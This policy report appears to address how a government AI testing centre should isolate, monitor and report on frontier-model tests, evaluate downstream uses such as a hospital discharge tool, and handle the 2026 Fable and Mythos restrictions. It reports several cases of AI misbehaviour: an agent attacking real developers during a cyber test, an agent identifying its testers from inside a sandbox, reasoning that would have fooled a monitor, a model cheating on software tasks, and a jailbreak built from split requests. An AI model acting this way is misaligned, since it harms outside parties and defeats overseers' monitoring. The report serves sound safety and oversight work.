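UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The simplest way to do this is to disconnect it from the internet. When agents need software, staff can put copies on a local server. If a test requires websites, staff can limit access to a short list of approved ones, as the federal centre does in its hacking tests. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

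Staff should also check the isolation before every run, because Anthropic's incidents came from a setting that people believed was correct. A short program on the agent's machine could try to connect to systems outside the test environment, and the test would start only if it could not. UK AISI has gone further by using frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations.

Isolation also means limiting what an agent can learn about its surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an open-source agent, OpenClaw, had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite the precautions taken. The agent had also inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent with that information could tailor an attack to its testers, or detect that it was being tested and behave better. Wiping the machines and closing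 every account between runs would stop agents from leaving notes for one another.

These precautions make the tests less realistic. A real attacker can search the internet for a tool that the testers forgot to copy, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do. A laboratory can reduce the error by adding tools that agents try to download, but it should accept some loss of accuracy rather than risk an attack on a stranger's software project.

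### Watching the tests as they run

UK AISI is building monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. The monitor should focus on what the agent does, such as opening an account or contacting an address that is not on the approved list. Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but the monitor must not accept it without checking. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it sound legitimate.

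A laboratory also has to look for what earlier monitoring missed. After the incident, UK AISI scanned around 40,000 old test transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A review of that size requires AI help, and it is possible only if the laboratory has kept its records.

### Planning for an incident

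The federal centre wrote voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA that apply to this kind of testing. NIST gives their full title as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Because a government laboratory also evaluates models, the centre should meet the standard it recommends to companies.

One of the ten practices is to notify the government. A government laboratory could do that without telling anyone outside the laboratory. A federal plan should therefore list outside contacts: CISA if an agent has attacked an outside network, the model's developer, and the owner of the attacked system. UK AISI told GitHub before publishing its report and worked with the company to notify the users the agent had approached.

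The plan should also say who can stop every test at once without waiting for a senior official's approval. UK AISI's staff stopped their runs and cut off internal access to the most capable models, which is possible at short notice only if the controls already exist. A federal laboratory could practise this twice a year with a staged alarm.

An investigation also needs an outside reviewer, because a laboratory investigating its own mistake has as much reason to be lenient as a company does. UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for independent review. For classified tests, the centre would need a reviewer with security clearance, and it would be much better to choose one before anything goes wrong.

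### Protecting weights and dangerous findings

A laboratory that holds a model's weights should keep them on separate machines from those that run the agent's commands, so that an agent that takes complete control of its practice computer still has no route to a copy of itself. The laboratory should guard versions with reduced safeguards almost as carefully as the weights, even when it only reaches those versions over the internet, because someone with a stolen password could misuse them.

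Safeguard tests also produce material that an attacker would want, such as working jailbreaks, answers to dangerous questions and code that exploits unpatched flaws. Most staff need only the scores. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a workable arrangement from the incident investigation: a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic read the full transcripts, and a larger group saw versions with the sensitive details removed. Testers should report a new jailbreak to the model's developer first, as security researchers report a software flaw to the company that can fix it. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how to adapt that practice to AI safeguards. This reporting works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can fix only the next version.

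## How would the research cover high-risk downstream uses?

Agencies that already run or oversee hospitals, banks, transport and benefits would do most of this research, and NIST would supply test methods and results on the underlying models. NIST has built several such methods since 2024, but its pilot with ordinary users involved chatbots that gave advice on television, cooking and travel. Federal rules require testing of "high-impact" AI only when an agency uses it, so they do not cover its use by private hospitals or banks.

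### From the model to the patient

A foundation model becomes a product when someone gives it data, instructions and tools and offers it to users. Any of these can introduce errors that a test of the model alone would miss. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* says that technical tests "cannot anticipate the many ways that a model might be used". It adds that bias matters far more once someone uses the model to decide on loans, health care or prison terms.

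The model in the hospital's discharge tool may have scored well on short, clear notes, but real records can run to hundreds of pages and contain contradictions. The software company decides which pages the model sees and instructs it to keep the summary short. The doctor checking the draft may be at the end of a twelve-hour shift. An error rate that would be acceptable in meeting minutes could lead to a patient's death if one of the errors is a missed penicillin allergy.

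Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wants to know whether the tool is safe for its own hospitals. (The figures here are invented.) Its testers could start with the model alone, giving it 500 short notes and checking each summary against the original. If the model leaves out one allergy in twenty, they can reject it without testing the whole tool. A good score would show only that the model can summarize a note it sees in full. This test would not reveal that the finished tool cuts off long records.

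To find that out, they have to test the whole tool. They could write records for 600 imaginary patients with a penicillin allergy, and mention it sometimes in the allergy list, sometimes in a ten-year-old letter and sometimes on a scanned page. Suppose the tool drops allergies from the longest records, and the company fixes the fault. If the tool then handles 600 new patients without an omission, the testers can rule out only error rates above about one in 200, with 95% confidence. The tool could still omit the allergy for up to 500 of every 100,000 patients who have one. Imaginary records are also likely to be tidier than real ones.

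Patients go home with the summary the doctor signed, so VA would next need a trial in which some doctors use the tool and others write summaries themselves. If 2% of the tool's drafts leave out something important and doctors catch three quarters of those omissions, 0.5% of signed summaries will still have one. If doctors working alone leave out something important in 1% of summaries, the tool has made patients safer. But if doctors get used to good drafts and start catching only a quarter of the omissions, the rate rises to 1.5%. A four-week trial would probably end too early to show this, and doctors who know researchers are watching may read more carefully than usual.

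Monitoring can detect the effects of later changes. The developer may replace the model, the software company may rewrite its instructions, or a hospital may start using the tool for psychiatric patients. VA staff could compare a random sample of signed summaries with the full records each month and repeat the 600-patient test after every update. But once every ward uses the tool, there is no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the tool caused a rise in allergic reactions. Some omissions of a penicillin allergy will also go unnoticed because the patient never takes penicillin.

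The software company should do the first two kinds of test, and VA staff should repeat a sample of them. VA should run the trial and the monitoring.

### What NIST learned from ARIA

NIST has tried a version of this approach in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing: model testing to confirm that an application can do what its developer claims, red teaming to stress-test it, and field testing to see how people use it in ordinary conditions. The field tests take place in NIST's test environment, so ARIA has no equivalent of monitoring a product in service.

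Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications did one or more of three deliberately harmless jobs, each standing in for something more serious:

- **TV Spoilers** had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information.
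- **Meal Planner** had to respect a user's diet, as a stand-in for the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder** had to give accurate travel advice, as a stand-in for models that confidently state falsehoods.

NIST counted both wrongly revealing and wrongly withholding information as violations, so an application could not score well by refusing every question.

In model testing, NIST sent each application a fixed set of prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs that a person with coeliac disease could eat. Red teamers tried to provoke failures, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers asked about meals, trips and programmes of their own choosing, then filled in a questionnaire. One question was whether they would prepare the meal or take the trip.

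NIST combined the testers' answers with experts' marking of the conversations to give risk scores out of 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. NIST (2025) published three examples:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Pathfinder) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B (TV Spoilers) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C (Meal Planner) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

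NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different job. Each application's overall score equals the worst of its three levels, and a different level was worst each time. Testing application C only with ordinary users would have made it look fairly safe. But that result is based on only eight prompts, and the scores don't yet have margins of error, which NIST plans to add.

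Experts and users also disagreed. In application C's field tests, the risk score was 3.56 from the experts' marking and 2.03 from the users' answers. Users of application B reported no spoilers but gave it middling marks for helpfulness and completeness, so their risk score of 5.00 was higher than the experts' 3.58. A hospital that judged its discharge tool by asking doctors whether they liked it could keep a tool with hidden errors or drop a safe one that irritates them.

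Marking the conversations was difficult. Seven expert annotators worked through 508 of them and reached the question of whether an application had broken its rules 741 times. They answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%). If experts can't always tell whether a chatbot has spoiled a television series, they will probably struggle with medical summaries too, unless specialists write very precise marking rules.

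ARIA is good evidence that a government laboratory can run all three kinds of test on one product, but it has produced little public information about high-risk products. It has also had limited staff. Technical.ly reported in 2024 that about 20 people were contributing, including social scientists and statisticians, none of them full-time. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day ARIA exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST had not released the results when the article appeared.

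NIST published the pilot results in November 2025 and said it would test applications in a wider range of settings. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that one number was often not enough to describe a system. Later versions are meant to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they will tolerate. An obvious next step would be to replace the meal planner with a real agency product, such as VA's discharge tool.

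### Fitting the test to the use

Banks and hospitals need different tests, and NIST cannot write all of them. In August 2026 it proposed a general method for organisations to design their own, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). An organisation decides what it wants to know, then works through four stages to put together a set of "events" and "tools". These produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure.

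For the discharge tool, an event might be a simulated shift in which doctors check thirty drafts, and a block might be how often they notice that a draft omits an allergy. The framework is meant to suit many kinds of AI, including agents and older statistical systems. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

With so much flexibility, however, two hospitals could test the same product in different ways and get results that can't be compared. An agency that oversees a sector could prevent this by setting one or two events that everyone runs, such as a shared set of imaginary patients, and letting each organisation choose the rest.

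NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, tests models on unseen data. A hospital or agency may have excellent test data that it can't publish, either for privacy reasons or because developers would train on it. It can instead give NIST the dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on that task (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish each model's score by name, with a measure of uncertainty.

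VA could eventually use NIST's testing programme to compare models for summarising records. However, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists only three initial tasks, all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. At launch, NIST had results for one model. It wants to build up to hundreds of tests and add enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data, but it has set no dates. It tests models in the order they arrive, though it would make more sense to start with those already in use in hospitals or benefit offices. Even when complete, the programme would test models and not the products built on them, so it could replace only the first of VA's tests.

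### Measuring uplift

Researchers use uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model, to measure both benefits and dangers. They might test whether doctors write better summaries with the discharge tool, or whether biology students with a chatbot complete a harmless laboratory procedure more often than students without one.

The researchers assign people at random to use the model or to work without it. If people chose for themselves, the keenest or most skilled might all pick the model, and nobody could tell whether the model or the people caused any difference in results. The control group also needs a realistic alternative, because giving them nothing would exaggerate the model's contribution. Doctors without the discharge tool should have the hospital's usual software, and biology students should have textbooks and an internet search.

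Researchers should choose the main outcome before the study begins. A company selling the discharge tool would probably choose minutes saved, whereas a patient would choose serious errors in the signed summary. The study can measure both, but if researchers measure ten outcomes and choose the main one afterwards, one will quite often look good by chance.

A British trial shows why the control group and the outcome matter. In late 2024 the government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no control group. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no solid evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive.

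The smaller the effect researchers want to detect, the more people they need. Suppose 20% of biology students complete a procedure without a model's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% with that help, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers need about 80 people in each group. To detect a rise to 30%, they need about 290. Studying rare errors takes even larger samples. Detecting a fall in faulty discharge summaries from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 summaries in each group, and more in practice, because summaries by the same doctor tend to resemble one another.

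Studies of this size take months to approve, recruit for and run, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. People also get better at using AI, and it becomes harder to find a control group that doesn't already rely on it.

Some results apply to newer models better than others. If an old study found that a model helped novices with dangerous biology, a newer model will probably help at least as much unless its safeguards are better. An old study that found no effect offers little reassurance about a newer model. For a product like the discharge tool, a good result may no longer hold after the developer changes the model, because a model that is better in general can still be worse at this particular job.

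An agency can shorten the delay by keeping the tasks, marking rules, ethics approval and a list of willing participants ready. It could run cheap automated tests on every new model and repeat the full study only when those scores change a lot.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to such studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. A shared method would be especially useful here because different agencies' studies are hard to compare if their control groups have different tools.

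The administration's interest in uplift is partly economic. Its AI Action Plan calls for measuring how much AI increases productivity in particular fields, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). CAISI also expects its research with OpenMined on private data to help measure "workforce or productivity uplift". A study that recruits hundreds of nurses or benefits officers to measure how fast they work should also count their errors, since this would add little to the cost.

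### Watching products in use

In 2025 the federal centre held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort the work into six kinds. The questions in this table apply them to the discharge tool:

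| Kind of monitoring | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the tool still include every serious allergy? |
| Operations | Does it work when the wards are busy? |
| Human factors | Do doctors still check the drafts? |
| Security | Has anyone hijacked it through a referral letter? |
| Compliance | Does it follow privacy law and hospital policy? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are patients better off across the whole hospital system? |

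Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the published papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Monitoring human factors is also the most likely way to discover that doctors have stopped reading the AI's output.

The report, published as NIST AI 800-4, surveys problems more than it gives instructions. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, were often unsure what to measure, and did not know what to do when they found something odd. Monitoring can also invade privacy. Someone has to read patients' records to find a missing allergy, but that person can be a hospital employee who is already allowed to see them. The software company and NIST would need only the counts, and perhaps a few examples with the names removed.

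Four of the report's eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out. The centre may therefore find it hard to turn the survey into the practical guidance that participants repeatedly requested.

The discharge tool also shows why reporting matters. If one hospital finds that the tool leaves out patients' allergies, the software company needs to fix it, other hospitals need a warning, and the model's developer may need to know too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants that covered malfunctions and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks. NIST says work remains on how to share information about incidents and how to divide duties among developers, deployers and users. Until that work is done, VA could settle these questions in its contracts, including the error rate at which a hospital would switch the tool off.

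### Which agency would study which use?

NTIA thought that in many cases the most effective way to reduce risk lies downstream of the model's weights. The agencies with the knowledge to work there are mostly the ones that already deal with the sector:

| Use | Possible lead | What it has that NIST lacks | A useful early study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | VA, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Hospitals, doctors and patient records | Errors in signed discharge summaries |
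| Finance | Banking regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Access to banks' records | Whether equally qualified applicants get the same answer |
| Transport | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and Federal Aviation Administration | Crash and incident reports | How operators respond to wrong advice from an assistant |
| Energy | Department of Energy laboratories | Detailed simulations of the power grid | Whether operators catch an agent's unsafe instruction |
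| Benefits | Social Security Administration and VA | Past claims with known outcomes on appeal | How often a tool favours a rejection that officials later overturned |

These agencies can see only part of the problem. The FDA oversees AI that counts as a medical device, but a tool that only drafts paperwork may well fall outside that definition. A banking regulator can examine how a bank uses a model but usually has no relationship with the model's developer. The federal centre has that relationship, so it could tell the regulator when a new version behaves differently and pass the regulator's findings back to the developer.

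The AI Action Plan also calls for NIST to publish guidelines and resources for agencies to evaluate AI systems themselves. Agencies will need people who can use these materials. NIST could lend VA one or two experienced testers to help design its first study, and VA's own doctors could write the cases and mark the results.

### The government's own "high-impact" AI

The main AI rules for federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Rao and colleagues cite it as the source of agencies' duty to monitor AI continuously. The memorandum classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

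Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. The agency must also train the staff who use it, monitor it, ensure that people can intervene, and, where appropriate, give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using noncompliant systems, but an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, and limited pilots can be exempt.

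VA should treat the discharge tool as high-impact because the patient's next doctor may prescribe penicillin based on the summary alone, without ever opening the full record. This classification is debatable, since VA could argue that the doctor using the tool makes the decision and the tool only saves typing.

The memorandum lets each agency choose its own tests and pass mark. If an agency can't examine the model, it may send questions to the service and study the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get results back. The second option is much weaker because the vendor sees the questions and grades its own work, so an agency should run the test itself if it can.

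NIST lists an agreement between the centre and the General Services Administration that could save agencies some of this effort. One good test of a model before the government buys it for USAi, the shared federal AI service, could spare dozens of agencies from repeating it. The government also has the most influence before it buys, when it can still choose a competitor or insist on conditions. Useful conditions would include advance notice of changes to the model, access to logs and the right to retest after an update.

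Testing a model at the point of purchase, like any test of a model, covers only the uses tested. Passing a test for general office work on USAi would not show that a model can write discharge summaries, and the agreement may not help at all if VA buys a finished tool from a software company. VA would still need its own trial with doctors.

### Choosing among thousands of uses

In December 2024 federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI, and judged that 227 of them could affect people's rights or safety. Private companies have many more. A research team could study only a few in depth each year.

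Officials could start by multiplying the number of people affected by the chance of a serious error, then asking how bad the error would be. A benefits tool that handles a million claims a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them harms 10,000 people. A hospital discharge tool that causes ten severe allergic reactions harms far fewer, but some of them may die. There is no formula for weighing these harms against each other, so officials should publish their reasoning along with the list of uses they chose.

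The order of priority should also depend on whether anyone can undo the harm. In principle, a claimant can appeal against a wrong rejection. But if only one in ten appeals, the error is permanent for the other nine, and the benefits tool should move up the list. Researchers can check the appeal rate from appeal records before they test anything.

A fault in a widely used model deserves extra attention because one update could affect many products at once. Suppose an update makes a model more likely to drop the word "no" from a summary, and 200 medical and legal products rely on it. A short test of that model after each update would cost much less than 200 separate investigations. NTIA suggested tracking how widely people adopt an AI system as one indicator of risk. Developers of closed models could provide rough counts by sector, but the government would have to survey companies to track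 the use of open-weight models.

Among uses with similar risks, an agency should favour a study that could still change a decision. For VA, testing a tool it is about to buy would be more useful than testing one it is about to retire. Each year, an agency should also study one or two low-ranked uses picked at random. If those turn out to cause serious harm, the ranking method needs fixing.

### Privacy, deception and discrimination

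The federal centre's duties leave out most of what NTIA wanted on privacy, deception and human behaviour. They also do not clearly cover racial bias, which NTIA gave as an example of a risk indicator the government might measure. Other agencies deal with parts of this. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, acts against companies that misuse personal data. But none of them is clearly assigned to test foundation models for these problems across the products that use them.

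NIST has shown that it can test AI systems for discrimination. In 2019 it tested 189 face recognition algorithms, using photographs from government files. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Researchers could test a lending tool in a similar way, by sending it pairs of applications that are identical except for a name or an address and counting how often the answers differ.

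Current policy makes such research less likely. According to NIST's summary, the AI Action Plan calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. In April 2025 President Trump also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent. Neither instruction stops an agency from measuring whether a tool treats identical applicants differently.

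In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 17 other organisations urged NIST to add explicit civil rights requirements to its draft guidance for benchmarks, along with separate benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending (EPIC, 2026). Separate benchmarks are the more practical request, because a general language test won't show whether a landlord's screening tool rejects people unfairly.

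Deception is harder to measure, because the outcome is a change in what a person believes. The Action Plan suggests that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into formal guidance. That would help investigators spot fake recordings but would not show how easily a chatbot can mislead someone. To measure that, researchers could have volunteers discuss a financial product with a chatbot instructed to sell it, while a control group reads a plain description. They would test both groups' beliefs immediately afterwards and again a month later, then explain the deception to everyone involved. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would be a natural sponsor, working with social scientists from a university or another agency.

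Privacy tests can be simpler. VA could add fictional patients with distinctive details to the data that a discharge tool stores or learns from, then try to extract those details from another user's account. If the tool returns a made-up phone number, VA has found a leak without exposing a real patient's data. Finding no leak would be weaker evidence, since a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

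## What happens to the findings?

Results on American models go mainly to the developer and to other officials, and the public sees little of them. Officials can use a result to restrict a model, warn the companies most at risk or decide what to buy, but no published rule links specific results to specific actions. In June 2026 the government forced one of the world's most capable models off the market because of a report by Amazon, not a test by government staff. That week, news broke that the White House had told the federal centre to stop publishing its evaluations.

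### Indicators, thresholds and prepared responses

NTIA wanted the government to choose in advance, for each risk, at least one leading indicator, a threshold for it, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as a test score, or social, such as how easily people can buy a material they would need alongside the model. If an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would "consider intervening", taking the model's benefits into account. They might restrict access to the model or control the dangerous material instead.

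One example is the closed model that can guide a biology student through advanced laboratory work, though the threshold and results here are invented. The indicator is the increase in the share of students who complete a harmless stand-in procedure when they use the model instead of textbooks and a web search, and the threshold is 10 percentage points. If the model crosses it, officials ask the developer to strengthen its safeguards, ask DNA suppliers to check their customers more strictly, and warn developers who plan to publish the weights of similar models.

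The centre recruits 600 students and gives half of them the model. The success rate is 34% with the model and 20% without it. This 14-point rise is above the 10-point threshold, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true rise could be as small as 7. Unless officials have already agreed whether the estimate or the bottom of the range has to pass the threshold, they can argue for whichever suits them. It would make sense to act on the estimate for less disruptive measures, such as stricter checks on DNA orders, and to ask for stronger evidence before restricting a model that millions of people use.

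The centre estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, trailed by six months overall. If open-weight models trailed by the same amount in biology, DNA suppliers would have about six months to prepare before anyone could download a comparable model.

Current practice is closest to NTIA's design in the area of hacking, where Executive Order 14409 provides for a benchmark, a threshold and a period of early access. But the framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which NTIA's design was meant for, and the order provides for no further response if early access reveals something alarming.

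The government has not published a threshold for biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets out two. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached only the lower threshold, and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. This is closer to NTIA's design than anything the government has published on biology. However, Anthropic itself wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and made the final judgement.

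### What a developer can do with a result

A developer needs more than a score to fix a flaw. One private firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic then read the transcripts and learned details that neither it nor an official could have learned from the count alone. In one case, the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which Anthropic's rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into harmless-looking requests and never shown the model the overall aim. Only four of those ended in a working attack, each with help from a second, weaker model.

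Government testers can provide the same kind of help. OpenAI and Anthropic both credit UK AISI for it in their 2026 model reports, but neither credits the American centre. Anthropic also credits UK AISI with testing Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges. But Anthropic's account of outside attacks on the cyber safeguards of Fable 5.1, released in September, names three private firms and no government tester. UK AISI may be absent because the White House asked companies to hold back new models from it.

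A lack of credits is only weak evidence that the centre finds nothing useful, because developers choose what to put in these reports and officials may ask them to leave out sensitive results. Still, outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the centre's work has made any released model safer. Developers could say how many problems the centre reported and how many they fixed, without describing any of them.

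A developer may not always see the results for its own model either. If Senator Budd (2026) is right that the NSA director decides when to share the classified assessments, a company could lend the government its best model for a month and learn little about what the testers found.

### What other agencies need

Other agencies need the same result in different forms. If a model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, CISA needs to know which products are vulnerable so it can warn the utilities that use them. A banking regulator needs to know whether an ordinary criminal could afford the attack. The VA would want to know whether someone could hijack the model behind its discharge tool.

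Classification makes it harder to warn the people who have to fix the problem. CISA may have staff who can read a secret report, but the engineer who has to patch a water plant's computers probably can't. The warning therefore has to include what to fix but leave out how the model broke in.

### The Mythos and Fable restrictions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Three days after the release, the company received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government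 had used export controls, which NTIA had mentioned in 2024 as a possible legal route.

The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that all eight other models the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing it down, but a cybersecurity chief executive who saw the research also told Fortune (2026) that it wasn't geared towards offensive use.

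If Anthropic is right, a quick comparison with older models would have shown that the technique gave attackers nothing new. The centre is well equipped to make that comparison. Yet its tests, apparently run days before the order, seem to have had little effect on the decision.

The centre had a clearer role in lifting the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. But if the centre thought the old safeguards were strong too, its findings were also an argument against imposing the controls. Transformer attributes the lifting of the controls to pressure on the Commerce Department from Treasury Secretary Bessent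 and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The tests may have helped them make their case, but there is no public evidence that the tests decided the outcome.

The episode also showed that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. The government could adopt a similar scale, have the centre do the scoring, and decide in advance which scores justify a call to the developer and which justify a ban.

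### The delay to GPT-5.6

In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers at the White House's request. According to a source quoted by Axios, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model because it had "Mythos-like" capability.

The results of the centre's further tests are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes OpenAI made before the wider release fixed the problems the centre had found. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* does report a result from METR's tests, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment.

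Officials also disagree in public about what a good result means. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. About a week later, a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted", Axios reports. A poor test result has no formal effect if permission isn't required, but if it is required in practice, developers need to know what result they need to get it.

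In both cases the centre supplied tests and more senior officials made the decisions. This division of work is reasonable if those officials see the results in time and say how they used them. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This could get results to decision-makers faster, but it has also raised concerns about the centre's independence.

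### The order to stop publishing

Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the instruction. It came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share results within the government.

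Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and asked only that the centre publish "to the extent possible".

The centre was publishing again by July, at least on Chinese models. NIST lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, and assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. These reports include scores for some American models, but only for comparison with the Chinese ones, whereas the 2024 joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed an American model in its own right.

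The centre can easily defend publishing mainly on Chinese models while an American model is unreleased, because the developer has lent it in confidence, but this is harder to defend after the release. Budd's argument about helping businesses applies even more strongly to American models, which American hospitals and banks are probably more likely to use. The imbalance also makes the centre's criticism of Chinese models look more like trade promotion than it should.

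### The unpublished framework

The White House has also not published its August framework for reviewing frontier models, which the executive order neither requires nor forbids it to do. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

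Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft of the White House's AI model evaluation framework in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Companies that weren't there complain that they cannot prepare for a review whose terms they haven't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right wanted the White House to publish the document.

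The White House still hadn't published its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for records about it, and the government released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, called secret criteria "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The released pages show no abuse, but with so much blacked out they can hardly rule it out.

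### How much should the government keep secret?

Some of what testers produce is plainly dangerous to publish, such as working exploits or a model's instructions for growing a pathogen. Scores are less dangerous. Anthropic, for example, reports that Mythos 5.1 built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against an old version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed, but the company did not publish the exploits. Attackers may learn from a score which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking, but they can usually learn that from the developer's own announcements.

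Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold findings before a model is released. The centre depends on companies giving it access to their models, and a company that reads about its unreleased product in a government report may not share another. The argument is weaker once the product is on sale, but it still applies to details of training methods and filters that a competitor could copy.

A detailed report could also show foreign rivals and attackers which dangers the government's tests miss. Private test tasks have to stay secret, but whether to publish exact thresholds is harder to decide. Developers need to know a threshold to plan for a review or challenge a mistake, but they could also adjust a model to score just below it.

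The Fable case is a good argument for letting outsiders check the evidence. Anthropic says the government at first described the suspected jailbreak only verbally. Once Anthropic had the report, it could compare Fable 5 with other models, and it produced evidence that the government may have overlooked. Publishing the report would have been unwise while the jailbreak still worked, but officials could have shown it to Anthropic before issuing the order.

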